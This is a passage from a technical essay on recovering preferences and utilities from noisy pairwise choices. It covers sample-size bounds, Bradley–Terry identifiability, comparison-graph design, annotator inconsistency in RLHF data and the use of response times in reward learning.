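where k describes how quickly choices become random as two gambles get closer in utility. With three prizes and k = 1, the exponent is 20, and halving the error multiplies the bound by about a million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the number of comparisons actually needed may be far smaller. Still, convergence in the limit doesn't mean that an experiment of realistic size will get close.

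Theorem 3 also requires the class to have a finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of comparisons that can be chosen so that every possible pattern of answers fits some candidate in the class. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, describe it as the largest sample size at which a theory is "never falsifiable". For Tom, the VC dimension is 1. Any single choice fits some ideal temperature, but no ideal temperature fits if he chooses both 19°C over 21°C and 24°C over 22°C.

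Other theories are much more flexible. Under *max–min expected utility*, a person who is unsure of the probabilities considers several sets of them and judges each gamble by its lowest expected utility across those sets. Basu and Echenique show that this theory has an infinite VC dimension when there are at least three states of the world, so Theorem 3 gives no bound for it.

### Indifference must almost never come up

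Theorems 2 and 3 also assume that the observer has zero probability of drawing a pair the person is indifferent between. For Tom, those are the pairs whose midpoint is exactly 21°C, and a random draw from a continuum will practically never produce one. But if his thermostat had only whole degrees, the pair 20°C and 22°C would come up regularly.

In that case, as Chambers and colleagues explain, the data would only partly identify the preference. An indifferent Tom might pick 22°C over 20°C seven times out of ten out of habit. The observer would see the same pattern if Tom strictly preferred 22°C but chose 20°C by mistake three times out of ten.

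On a continuum, offering a choice between 20.1°C and 22°C can settle the question. But if Nadia finds answers B and C equally good, a finite list may contain no slightly better version of B to compare with C. Local strictness doesn't help either, because the only pair on the list arbitrarily close to (B, C) is (B, C) itself. The condition would require her to strictly prefer one of the two.

The Kemeny-minimising estimator can't detect the indifference between B and C either. If the candidates include complete indifference, that candidate always achieves the best possible fit. If the observer excludes every candidate with an indifference, she can never conclude that B and C are equally good. Collecting more forced choices changes neither result. She could repeat the question and assume that an indifferent person picks each option half the time, but her conclusion would depend on that assumption.

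Treating the wording of an answer as almost continuous doesn't help either. Nadia would probably still be indifferent between B and C if someone changed a few more words. In that case her indifference is thick, which local strictness rules out.

### When do utilities converge too?

An observer can recover a preference perfectly and still get a useless utility function. For Tom, she might use

u(t) = 1 - |t - 21|/k,

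where t is the temperature. This represents his preference correctly for every positive k. But as k grows, the function flattens towards a constant 1, which represents complete indifference. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues give a similar example with gambles, in which the utilities become constant even though the observer keeps their overall size fixed.

Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1977 that utility functions can always be chosen so that they converge whenever the preferences do, but he doubted there was a simple general method for finding them. Chambers and colleagues show that, for gambles over money, it is enough to set the utility of the smallest amount to 0 and that of the largest to 1. Each amount in between then gets its utility from the gamble on those two that the person finds equally good, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. Estimates of the utilities therefore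 converge when estimates of the preference do. The result also covers several theories of choice in which people are unsure of the probabilities.

They also prove a version that allows for mistakes, for options such as baskets of goods. A basket's utility is the number c for which the person is indifferent between the basket and c units of every good. The observer picks, from a given class, the utility function that agrees with the most choices. Under certain restrictions on the class, her estimates converge to the true utility function as she sees more choices.

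This version, however, needs a stronger assumption about mistakes. The probability of picking the better option must stay above some fixed level greater than one half, even when the two options are almost equally good. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't satisfy this assumption, because the probability approaches 50% as the score difference shrinks. A difference of 0.04, for example, gives a probability of just 51%. Theorem 2 can still apply to someone who chooses this way, because it requires only that the probability exceed one half, but it guarantees only that the observer recovers the person's ranking.

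## How many error-prone comparisons are needed to rank a fixed set of options?

When the options form a continuum, mistakes can average out over similar pairs. A fixed list may contain no similar pairs, so the observer has to repeat her questions or combine the answers to different questions.

### One pair

Suppose Tom prefers answer A to answer B and picks A with probability p > 1/2. We ask him n times, assume his choices are independent, and go with the majority.

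The majority can only mislead us if Tom picks B in at least half of the rounds. Take any particular sequence of answers in which he does. Its probability is a product of n factors, and at least half of them are 1 - p, the smaller of the two numbers, so the product is at most (p(1 - p))^(n/2). There are 2^n possible sequences, so the chance of a wrong majority is at most

2^n × (p(1 - p))^(n/2) = (1 - 4(p - 1/2)²)^(n/2) ≤ exp(-2n(p - 1/2)²).

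The first step uses the identity 4p(1 - p) = 1 - 4(p - 1/2)², and the second uses the inequality 1 - x ≤ exp(-x).

If p is 0.6, this bound falls to 5% after 150 answers. If p is 0.51, it takes about 15,000, because p is ten times closer to one half and the bound depends on the square of that distance. The bound overstates the number needed. An exact calculation gives about 65 answers when p is 0.6 and 6,800 when p is 0.51. Even 65 is a lot when the options take time to read. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared chatbot responses and took 10.4 minutes on average to choose between two from the same model. At that pace, 65 answers about one pair take more than 11 hours.

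If Tom is indifferent and picks each option exactly half the time, no number of answers can confirm it, because any record that fits p = 0.5 fits p = 0.5001 almost equally well. We can only put limits on p. After n answers that split about evenly, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.98/√n either side of the observed share, so a margin of two percentage points takes about 2,400 answers, and a margin of one point takes about 9,600.

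### Sorting a longer list

A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, but if Tom's preferences are transitive, we can skip most of them. To add a new answer to those we have already ranked, we compare it with the one in the middle. If Tom prefers the new answer, it belongs in the top half, so we compare it with the middle of that half, and so on. Each comparison halves the number of possible places, so the hundredth answer needs at most seven comparisons.

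Ranking all 100 answers this way takes at most 573 comparisons. No method can guarantee a full ranking with fewer than 525, because m comparisons with two possible outcomes can distinguish at most 2^m rankings, and there are 100 × 99 × … × 1 possible rankings. Sorting d options takes about d log₂ d comparisons.

This saving makes each mistake more serious, because one wrong answer can put an option in the wrong half of the list, and later comparisons only decide where in that half it goes. We could repeat each comparison and take the majority answer. To keep the chance of any wrong majority among the 573 comparisons below 5%, the bound requires 468 answers per comparison at p = 0.6, or about 268,000 in total. That is only about three times as many per comparison as for a single pair, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Uriel Feige and colleagues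 showed in 1994 that a method that backtracks when later answers suggest an earlier one was wrong needs only a constant multiple of d log d answers.

These calculations assume that Tom is right at least 60% of the time on every pair, including neighbours in the ranking. Neighbours are usually the hardest to tell apart, and if he is right about some of them only 51% of the time, most of the comparisons will go to those pairs. Sorting also requires the observer to choose each question based on earlier answers. If she has to choose all the pairs in advance, she can instead fit scores to the whole batch of answers.

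### When do Bradley–Terry scores exist?

Some batches of comparisons have no best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, and others have more than one solution. The condition for a unique solution is that, however we split the options into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Lester Ford gave this condition in 1957, and David Hunter used it in a widely cited 2004 paper on fitting the model.

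Raising the score of every option in one group by the same amount doesn't affect the predictions for comparisons within either group. If the raised group has never lost to the other, its wins become more probable, so a bigger increase always fits better and there is no best one. If the two groups have never met, the increase doesn't change the fit, so infinitely many sets of scores are equally good. But if each group has beaten the other, moving them too far apart makes some recorded win nearly impossible. The best scores are then finite, and they are unique apart from the arbitrary zero point, because the log-likelihood is concave and has a single peak.

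A perfectly consistent set of answers therefore never satisfies Ford's condition. If there are no cycles, some option has never lost, and that option alone is an unbeaten group. Software can still return finite scores if it penalises large ones or limits them, but the size of the top option's lead then depends partly on the penalty or limit. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) assume such a limit in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* and show that the worst-case error grows without bound if the limit does.

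We can see the problem of groups that never meet by drawing a *comparison graph*, with a point for each option and a line for each pair that someone compared. Suppose A beats B in nine rounds out of ten, C beats D in three out of four, and nobody compares any other pair:

A — B        C — D

The best-fitting gaps are 2.20 between A and B and 1.10 between C and D. Scores of 2.20, 0, 1.10 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit the data as well as scores of 2.20, 0, 101.10 and 100, but A is the best option in the first set and worse than both C and D in the second. A single comparison between B and C would connect the graph, but the winner's pair would then never have lost to the other pair, so the best-fitting gap between B and C would be infinite. If B and C are compared twice and each wins once, they get equal scores, and the ranking is A, then B and C tied, then D.

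Comparisons of chatbot answers usually have a disconnected graph, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt and each prompt forms a separate piece.

### Which pairs should people compare?

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, a connected comparison graph is enough to recover the scores from unlimited data, but with limited data the graph's shape strongly affects how accurate the estimates are.

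Suppose we have ten options of about equal quality and 900 comparisons to spread evenly over the pairs we choose. In a *path*, we line up the options and compare each one only with the next. Each of the nine pairs gets 100 comparisons, and the estimated gap between neighbours has a standard error (a typical random error) of about 0.2. To estimate the gap between the two ends, we add up all nine gaps, which raises the standard error to 0.6. In a *star*, we compare every option with the same central one. Each pair again gets 100 comparisons, but any two options are at most two steps apart, so the standard error is at most 0.28. In a *barbell*, we split the options into two groups of five, compare every pair within each group, and compare a single pair across the groups.

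The table gives the standard error for the two options that are hardest to compare. Its last column gives Shah and colleagues' results on how the total squared error of the scores scales with the number of options d and the number of comparisons n, up to constant factors.

| Shape | Pairs compared | Largest standard error | Growth of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 45 | 0.20 | d²/n |
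| Star | 9 | 0.28 | d²/n |
| Barbell | 21 | 0.41 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Path | 9 | 0.60 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |

Doubling the number of options therefore takes about four times as many comparisons if the comparison graph has a good shape, and at least eight times as many if it is a path or a barbell. Comparing every pair isn't necessary. When data are scarce, Shah and colleagues recommend *expander* graphs, in which each option is compared with only a few others but every large group of options has many links to the rest.

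They also tested some of these shapes on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. For each task, 140 workers estimated the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five shapes and fitted scores to the answers of five workers at a time. Comparing every pair gave the best results overall and the path gave the worst, as the theory predicts. In separate experiments, workers got 6% of comparisons wrong for circles and 40% wrong for the number of spelling mistakes in a text, so average accuracy can be as low as 0.6 in practice.

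The star does well only because the Bradley–Terry model turns winning percentages into distances. If A beats the central option 90% of the time and B beats it 60% of the time, the model ranks A above B although the two were never compared. If we instead assume that the better option wins any comparison with the same probability, as in the simplest models of noisy sorting, we can conclude only that A and B are both better than the central option. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that, under this weaker assumption, even unlimited data on a connected graph may not reveal the ranking if a large group of options are never compared with each other.

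### Close options and missing links

When the options' scores are far apart, larger errors in estimating them can still leave the order correct. Pukdee and colleagues analyze Bradley–Terry training by combining this gap, which they call the *margin*, with a measure of *connectivity* that also applies to neural networks. If two scoring functions disagree about the answers we care about, connectivity measures the least they must also disagree about the pairs that people compared. If it is zero, the data may not distinguish two such functions.

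Their bound says that, with high probability and for any gap k,

share of pairs in the right order ≥ share of pairs with a gap of at least k - C/(k² × connectivity),

where C is larger for more flexible classes of scoring functions and shrinks as the data grow. It assumes that the true scores belong to the class.

They tested both parts on artificial data with 16 items and known scores. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, made the learned ranking more accurate, especially with few comparisons and on the pairs whose scores had originally been closest. They also varied how often high-scoring or low-scoring items appeared as the rejected option. Strongly favoring either kind reduced connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low and sometimes poor when it was high. Increasing connectivity helped only when the gaps between scores were already large.

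The researchers then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested them all on answers from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

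SHP has the smallest margin but gives higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety and have much lower connectivity to the general questions in the test. This fits the theory, but four datasets are limited evidence, and HH-RLHF does no better than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having nearly four times the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test data came from it too. Another reward model relabelled the test pairs, and accuracy measures agreement with those labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model trained on any of the four datasets would predict people's choices.

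Choosing pairs with larger margins can reduce connectivity. Developers often generate N answers to a prompt, select the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one from the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens the gaps but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are plentiful. In their idealised version the better answer always wins, so the scores can drift apart indefinitely, as Ford's condition implies.

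### If the link function is unknown

The observer can get a similar guarantee without knowing the link function. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, assume that people add an independent random error to each option's utility and rank the options by the totals. The observer doesn't need to know the distribution of the errors, but she must know an upper limit V on its variance. The logarithm of its density must also be concave, as it is for the normal and Gumbel distributions. She wants a ranking that puts two options in the wrong order only if their utilities differ by less than a tolerance ε.

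Under these assumptions, if two utilities differ by ε, the better option comes out ahead with a probability of at least 1/2 + ε/(2√(6V)), as long as ε is small compared with the errors. We can put this into the majority bound. For a single pair and an error probability of δ, it gives

n = 12 × (V/ε²) × ln(1/δ).

So halving the tolerance takes four times as many answers. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that ranking a whole list also takes on the order of V/ε² observations when each observation is a complete ranking, and that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

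If people name only their favourite from the list, the worst-case number is larger by a factor of 1/P, where P is the probability that the least popular option wins. If it wins once in 1,000 rounds, the factor is 1,000. The weakest options rarely win, so there is little evidence about their order.

### When the same mistake comes back

All these calculations assume that mistakes are independent. If Tom misreads answer A the same way every time, he will keep picking B, and the majority of his choices will be wrong however often we ask him.

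Partial dependence also does a lot of damage. If any two answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth only

n/(1 + (n - 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 150 answers are worth about nine, and no number of answers is ever worth more than ten.

Other comparisons can help if the mistakes on different pairs are unrelated. Tom may always pick B over A, but if A beats most of the options that beat B, we have good reason to rank A higher. In 2008, Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel studied this case, assuming that asking about a pair again always produces the same answer and that each pair's answer is independently right with some fixed probability above one half. They proved that, with high probability, the most likely ranking puts each of the d options within roughly log d places of its true position. Neighbours may still be in the wrong order,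 and asking more questions can't fix this.

Asking different people helps too, but only with mistakes that they don't share. If annotators generally favour longer answers, their mistakes on different pairs will tend to favour the longer answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency was systematically biased in a particular direction in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. We wouldn't expect the averages to move so far if those annotators had held the same opinions as the others and only added random noise. These were ratings and classifications rather than comparisons, but there is no obvious reason why comparisons would be different.

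### How often do people change their answers?

John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) asked 80 people to choose between the same 100 pairs of gambles on two different days. About a quarter of the choices changed. If someone picks the better option with probability p each time, independently, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 - p), so a 25% rate of change implies that p is about 0.85. At that accuracy, asking about a pair five times and taking the majority answer keeps the chance of error on that pair below 5%. However, this p is an average, and accuracy differs greatly between easy and hard pairs.

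Those differences are clear in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Participants decided which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, they gave their less common answer 10–18% of the time on average. On the uncontroversial pairs in the larger of the two studies, the figure was at most 1%. These numbers are lower than Hey and Orme's partly because Hey and Orme measured how often two answers to the same question differed. If someone gives her less common answer 14% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will differ 24% of the time.

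Careless clicks probably don't explain most of these changes. In the larger study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, even on controversial pairs. But confirmation is a weak check. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators chose between two AI-written texts, and researchers then swapped the two, presenting the rejected text as the chosen one. Of 50 annotators, 39 noticed none of their four swaps.

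For comparisons of AI answers, there is little evidence on how consistent individual people are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people and found their "slightly better" judgments so unstable that the researchers used only the 291 "much better" pairs to train and test their reward model. This removes a lot of noise, but also the comparisons that would show how to order answers of similar quality. Feng and colleagues report inconsistency of 14.5% for answers from models of very different ability and 33.2% for answers from a single model. But they gave the two presentation orders of each pair to different people, so these figures include disagreement between people as well as changes of mind.

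A low reversal rate doesn't show that the answers are right. Someone who makes the same mistake every time has a rate of zero, and she may repeat an answer only because she remembers it. A longer wait before repeating a question makes this less likely, but also gives her preferences time to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions of kidney decisions. On average, 6–20% of their answers to a repeated pair differed from their usual one, with more changes on harder pairs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, although the correlation was weak (-0.12). Some participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. For people like them, taking the majority answer across all sessions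 would mix earlier preferences with later ones. The choices alone don't show whether the change came from reflection or fatigue.

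## What do choice frequencies reveal about the order and strength of preference?

If Tom usually picks the same option when a question is repeated, his preference may be strong, because people confuse options more often when the options are close in value. Gustav Fechner used this idea in 1860 to measure sensations. People who lift two weights and try to pick the heavier one make more mistakes when the weights are nearly equal, and Fechner treated the smallest difference people can notice as one step of sensation.

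In 1927 Louis Thurstone extended the idea to qualities with no physical scale, such as the seriousness of crimes. In his model, each option makes an impression that varies from moment to moment, and the person picks the option with the stronger impression. If the variation is normally distributed, independent and equally large for every option, then

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) - u(B))/s),

where u is the average impression, which we can treat as utility, s is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Φ is the link function here. Replacing it with a slightly different S-shaped curve gives the Bradley–Terry model.

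Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee provided early evidence in 1951 that preferences behave this way. They repeatedly offered people bets to accept or refuse. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains that Mosteller and Nogee assumed someone who accepted a bet about half the time was indifferent between accepting and refusing it, and used these bets to estimate the utility of various sums of money. In the bets not used for the estimates, people didn't always pick the option with the higher estimated utility, but they picked it more often when its advantage was larger.

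### When do frequencies measure utility?

Gérard Debreu asked in 1958 what we can conclude without choosing a particular curve. Write p(A, B) for the probability of picking A over B, and suppose it depends only on the difference in utility, through some link function that rises with the difference. Then p(A, B) ≥ p(C, D) means that u(A) - u(B) ≥ u(C) - u(D). We can rearrange this as u(A) - u(C) ≥ u(B) - u(D), so the frequencies must satisfy

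p(A, B) ≥ p(C, D) if and only if p(A, C) ≥ p(B, D).

Debreu proved that this condition is also sufficient if there are enough options. Enough means that if Tom picks one option over A 60% of the time and another over A 90% of the time, then for every probability in between, there is an option he picks over A with that probability. Some utility function then puts the differences in utility between options in the same order as the choice frequencies.

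That function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Suppose Tom picks 21°C over 17°C as often as he picks 17°C over 15°C. The two differences in utility must be equal, so the utility of 17°C is halfway between the other two. If we set the zero point and unit by giving 15°C a utility of 0 and 21°C a utility of 1, then 17°C must get 0.5. We can find the temperature halfway in utility between 17°C and 21°C in the same way, give it 0.75, and continue until we have placed every temperature as precisely as we like.

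With a short list of options, there may be no option halfway between two others. Suppose Tom picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 80%. His frequencies show that the gap in utility between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, but not by how much, since utilities of 3, 1 and 0 fit this order and so do 100, 1 and 0.

Debreu's condition can also fail. Suppose Nadia picks answer B over answer C half the time, whether or not B has a typo, but always picks the clean version of B over the one with the typo. If frequencies depended only on utility differences, both versions of B would have the same utility as C, so she would pick each version half the time when comparing them. The two versions are easy to compare because they are otherwise identical, so her consistency doesn't mean that she cares much about typos.

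### How much depends on the noise?

The random part of a utility difference is often called *noise*. What an observer can learn from choice frequencies depends on what she assumes about this noise.

| Assumption about the noise | What frequencies determine |
|---|---|
| Known link function | The size of every utility difference, measured in units of the noise |
| Unknown link function, the same for all pairs | The order of the options and the order of the differences between them; with enough options, utility up to its zero point and unit |
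| Symmetric noise, which may differ between pairs | The order of the options only |
| Noise that averages zero, with no other restriction | Nothing |

Choice frequencies give the most information when the link function is known, but the inferred gaps in utility depend on which function the observer picks. Suppose Tom picks X over Z 99% of the time, Y over Z 90% and W over Z 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the utility gap between X and Y is about a third larger than the gap between Y and W. With Thurstone's normal curve, the two gaps are almost equal. If the probability rose in a straight line with utility, the first gap would be less than a third of the second.

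We can test these assumptions by asking Tom about the other pairs. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that he picks X over Y 92% of the time and Y over W 86%. The normal curve predicts about 85% for both, and the straight line predicts 59% and 80%. But the test requires many answers about each pair, and preference datasets for language models often contain only one per pair.

Even with the right link function, we can measure utility differences only relative to the noise. If Tom became less attentive and his noise doubled, all his fitted utility differences would halve, even though his preferences hadn't changed. So if Nadia picks A over B 90% of the time and Tom does so 75% of the time, we can't tell whether she has a stronger preference or is more careful.

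If the amount of noise can differ between pairs, this problem also affects comparisons within one person. Tom might pick A over Z 90% of the time because A is much better or because the two are easy to compare. If the noise is symmetric, meaning a deviation of any size is equally likely in either direction, he still picks the better option more than half the time. His frequencies therefore show which option he prefers in each pair, but not whether he has a stronger preference in one pair than in another.

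Without symmetry, we lose the order as well. Suppose Nadia regularly chooses between a short answer and a thorough one. On 60% of occasions she is in a hurry, and the short answer is better by 1 unit of utility. On the other 40% she needs the details, and the short answer is worse by 2. She picks the short answer 60% of the time, but its average advantage is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (-2) = -0.2.

The thorough answer is better on average. Her choices show how often the difference in utility is above zero, but not how far above or below zero it goes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, for any pair, either option could have the higher average utility unless she always picks the same one.

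They also give an example of asymmetric noise arising naturally. Someone repeatedly chooses between €1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of €20. She values a sum of m euros at m^α, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 as her attitude to risk changes. She takes the certain euro whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. Yet the gamble's average utility is 0.05 higher, because its advantage reaches 2.31 while its disadvantage never exceeds 0.83.

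This conclusion depends on how we compare utilities across her moods, though. The formula gives €1 a utility of 1 in every mood. If we instead gave €20 a utility of 1 in every mood, all her choices would stay the same, but the certain euro would be better on average, also by about 0.05. To say that the majority of her choices is misleading, we need a reason to prefer one scale to the other. We could avoid the issue by defining her preference as whatever she picks more often, but then we could no longer claim that the preferred option is better for her on average.

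Assumptions about noise have also affected the conclusions of real studies. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which David Buschena and David Zilberman compared theories of choice under risk on a single dataset. When they assumed that the noise was equally large for every pair, the data favoured alternatives to expected utility, but when they let it vary between pairs, none of the alternatives did better.

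### Why strength matters

If someone never changes her answers, they reveal only the order of her preferences. Suppose Nadia always picks a clean carpet over a faintly stained one, and a faintly stained carpet over a ruined one. We can't tell from her choices whether she considers the faintly stained carpet nearly as good as the clean one or nearly as bad as the ruined one.

An AI system may need to know how strong Nadia's preferences are, as well as their order. Suppose it can recommend a mild cleaner, which always leaves a faint stain, or a strong one, which removes the stain completely 90% of the time but ruins the carpet 10% of the time. If a ruined carpet has a utility of 0 and a clean one a utility of 1, the strong cleaner has an expected utility of 0.9. It is the better recommendation if the faint stain has a utility of 0.5 and the worse one if the faint stain has a utility of 0.95,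 although in both cases Nadia prefers a clean carpet to a faint stain and a faint stain to a ruined carpet.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar choice between a risky and a safe action to explain why reward models should learn strength of preference. Order is enough to pick the best of several answers, but reinforcement learning maximises an average score, so it may make the answer to one prompt much worse while making the answers to many others slightly better. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much better or worse the answers are.

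Strength estimated from frequencies may also be the wrong kind of strength for these decisions. Nadia always picks the answer without a typo, so a model fitted to her choices would put a large gap between the two answers. But she would probably not accept even a small risk of bad advice to avoid a typo, so a utility function based on gambles would put the two answers close together. A developer who uses Bradley–Terry scores to weigh risks assumes that the two scales agree.

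### What response times add

People usually take longer over close decisions, even when they only have to say which of two numbers is larger. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021), the published version of the 2018 paper, uses this pattern to replace assumptions about noise with response-time data.

They assume that the time a choice takes depends on the difference in utility at that moment, including the noise, and that larger differences lead to faster choices. The observer doesn't need to know how much faster. Suppose a person picks x with probability p and y otherwise. Let F_x(t) be the share of her choices of x that take at most t seconds, and F_y(t) the same for y. Then x is at least as good as y on average if

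F_y(t) ≤ (p/(1 - p)) × F_x(t) for all t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 - p makes this easier to interpret. For any time limit, she must pick x within the limit at least as often as y.

To see why this works, let D be the utility of x minus the utility of y at the moment of choice. Every time limit t corresponds to some difference v, because she decides within t seconds only if one option is ahead by at least v. So the criterion means that x is ahead by at least v at least as often as y is, for every v. The average of D equals

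the integral over all v > 0 of P(D ≥ v) - P(D ≤ -v),

and if the criterion holds, this is never negative.

In the example of the short and thorough answers, suppose a choice takes 6 seconds divided by the size of the difference. Nadia then takes 6 seconds when she picks the short answer and 3 seconds when she picks the thorough one. With a limit of 4 seconds, she picks the thorough answer 40% of the time and never picks the short one, so the criterion fails. Her 60% majority no longer counts as evidence that the short answer is better on average.

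The criterion doesn't show that the thorough answer is better either, because with a limit of 6 seconds she picks the short one more often. Her response times show that the thorough answer has the larger advantage when it is ahead, but not how much larger. If it were ahead by 1.2 instead of 2, the short answer would be better on average by 0.12, and her response times could still be the same if they depended on utility in a different way.

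The criterion would have held if she had picked the short answer faster than the thorough one. It also holds when both take equally long and p is at least one half. If p is one half and the two distributions of times are identical, the average difference must be zero. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the criterion recovers every preference when the noise is symmetric, as it is in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, so an observer who believes in one of these models loses nothing by using the criterion.

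### Predicting choices between options never compared

If the observer does assume symmetric noise, she can also use response times to rank two options that she never paired. Suppose Tom compares A with Z and B with Z, and picks Z less than half the time in each comparison. He prefers both A and B to Z, but these frequencies don't show whether he prefers A to B. The option he picks faster is presumably further above Z, but he has many response times for each comparison, and the observer has to decide which ones to use.

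Let v be A's average advantage over Z. Because the noise is symmetric, A's advantage exceeds v on half of all occasions. Tom picks A on all of those occasions, and they are his fastest choices of A. If he picks A with probability p, they make up a share

0.5/p = 1/(2p)

of his choices of A. So if we sort his choices of A from fastest to slowest and go that far through the list, we find the time he takes when A's advantage is exactly v. Comparing this time for A with the corresponding time for B shows which has the larger advantage over Z.

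Suppose Tom picks A over Z 60% of the time and B over Z 80% of the time. To compare A and B, we need the 83rd percentile of his response times when he picks A, and about the 63rd percentile when he picks B. If these are 6 and 9 seconds, Tom prefers A to B, even though he picks B over Z more often. Comparing average times, or the same percentile for both, could give the wrong answer.

With a common link function, we can use response times to predict how often Tom would pick A over B. If A is the better of the two, the probability is the share of all his choices between A and Z in which he picks A faster than the time we found for B. In those choices, A's lead over Z exceeds B's average lead.

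Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer tested both methods on choices between snacks. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, reports that the percentile rule correctly predicted 81% of the choices not used in the estimates. Predicted frequencies were less accurate, off by an average of about 24 percentage points.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then applied the percentile rule to two experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 each. The rule correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices, compared with 60% and 59% for the best of four standard methods. Response times may not explain all of this difference, because the standard methods assumed a particular formula for each person's attitude to risk, whereas the percentile rule could put the gambles in any order.

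Its advantage disappeared when the researchers assumed a common link function and predicted frequencies instead. In each experiment, at least one standard method had a smaller average error, though not the same method both times. The approach also needs a lot of data. People in these experiments faced the same pair at least 12 times, which would be impractical for most comparisons of chatbot answers.

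### Response times in reward learning

Reward-learning methods usually get by with fewer repetitions by assuming a more specific model of how people decide. In the *drift-diffusion model*, evidence for the two options accumulates over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The average speed of accumulation, or *drift*, is the utility difference d. If the threshold is 1, then

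P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-2d)), and average time = tanh(d)/d,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from -1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a different unit. The second solves much of the problem of the consistent chooser. If d rises from 2 to 4, the probability of picking A rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, which is almost impossible to detect, but the average time falls by nearly half.

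The two formulas also give a simple estimate of the utility difference:

d = (share of choices of A - share of choices of B)/average time.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the drift-diffusion model in an algorithm that chooses its own questions. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, report that this approach needs much less data than using choices alone, and they extend it to neural networks and existing datasets. Because the approach divides by an estimated response time, it is sensitive to errors in that estimate, so they design a training objective in which small errors largely cancel out. They prove that, for simple reward functions, error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, and much more slowly with their method. Their method also beat choice-only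 training in experiments with synthetic data and with images.

A reward model can be adapted to a new person from a few examples of her choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone aren't always enough, because each one shows only which option she prefers, not by how much. Dividing the choice by the response time adds information about the strength of the preference.

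These methods assume that everyone who answers has the same utilities, or at least that people of the same type do. If they don't, the simple estimate above can be badly wrong. Suppose d is 1 for 60% of annotators and -2 for the other 40%, so the average is again -0.2. Under the drift-diffusion model, the group picks A about 54% of the time, and the formula gives an estimate of 0.11, which has the wrong sign.

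*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by converting each response time into a weight for that choice. The weights make a person's weighted choice equal her own utility difference on average, whatever that difference is. Averaging the weighted choices over the whole group then gives the average utility difference (-0.2 in our example), even if each person answers only once and anonymously. The times also reveal the threshold, as long as everyone has the same one.

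With the drift-diffusion model, we can answer a question that the more general criterion left open, but only because the model specifies exactly how response time depends on utility. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that if some people are more cautious than others, a slow answer may reflect a higher threshold rather than a weaker preference. They tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The cosine similarity between their estimates and the average of individually fitted preferences was 0.998, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The usual Bradley–Terry fit reached about 0.994, so there was little room for improvement.

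### Do response times work for long texts?

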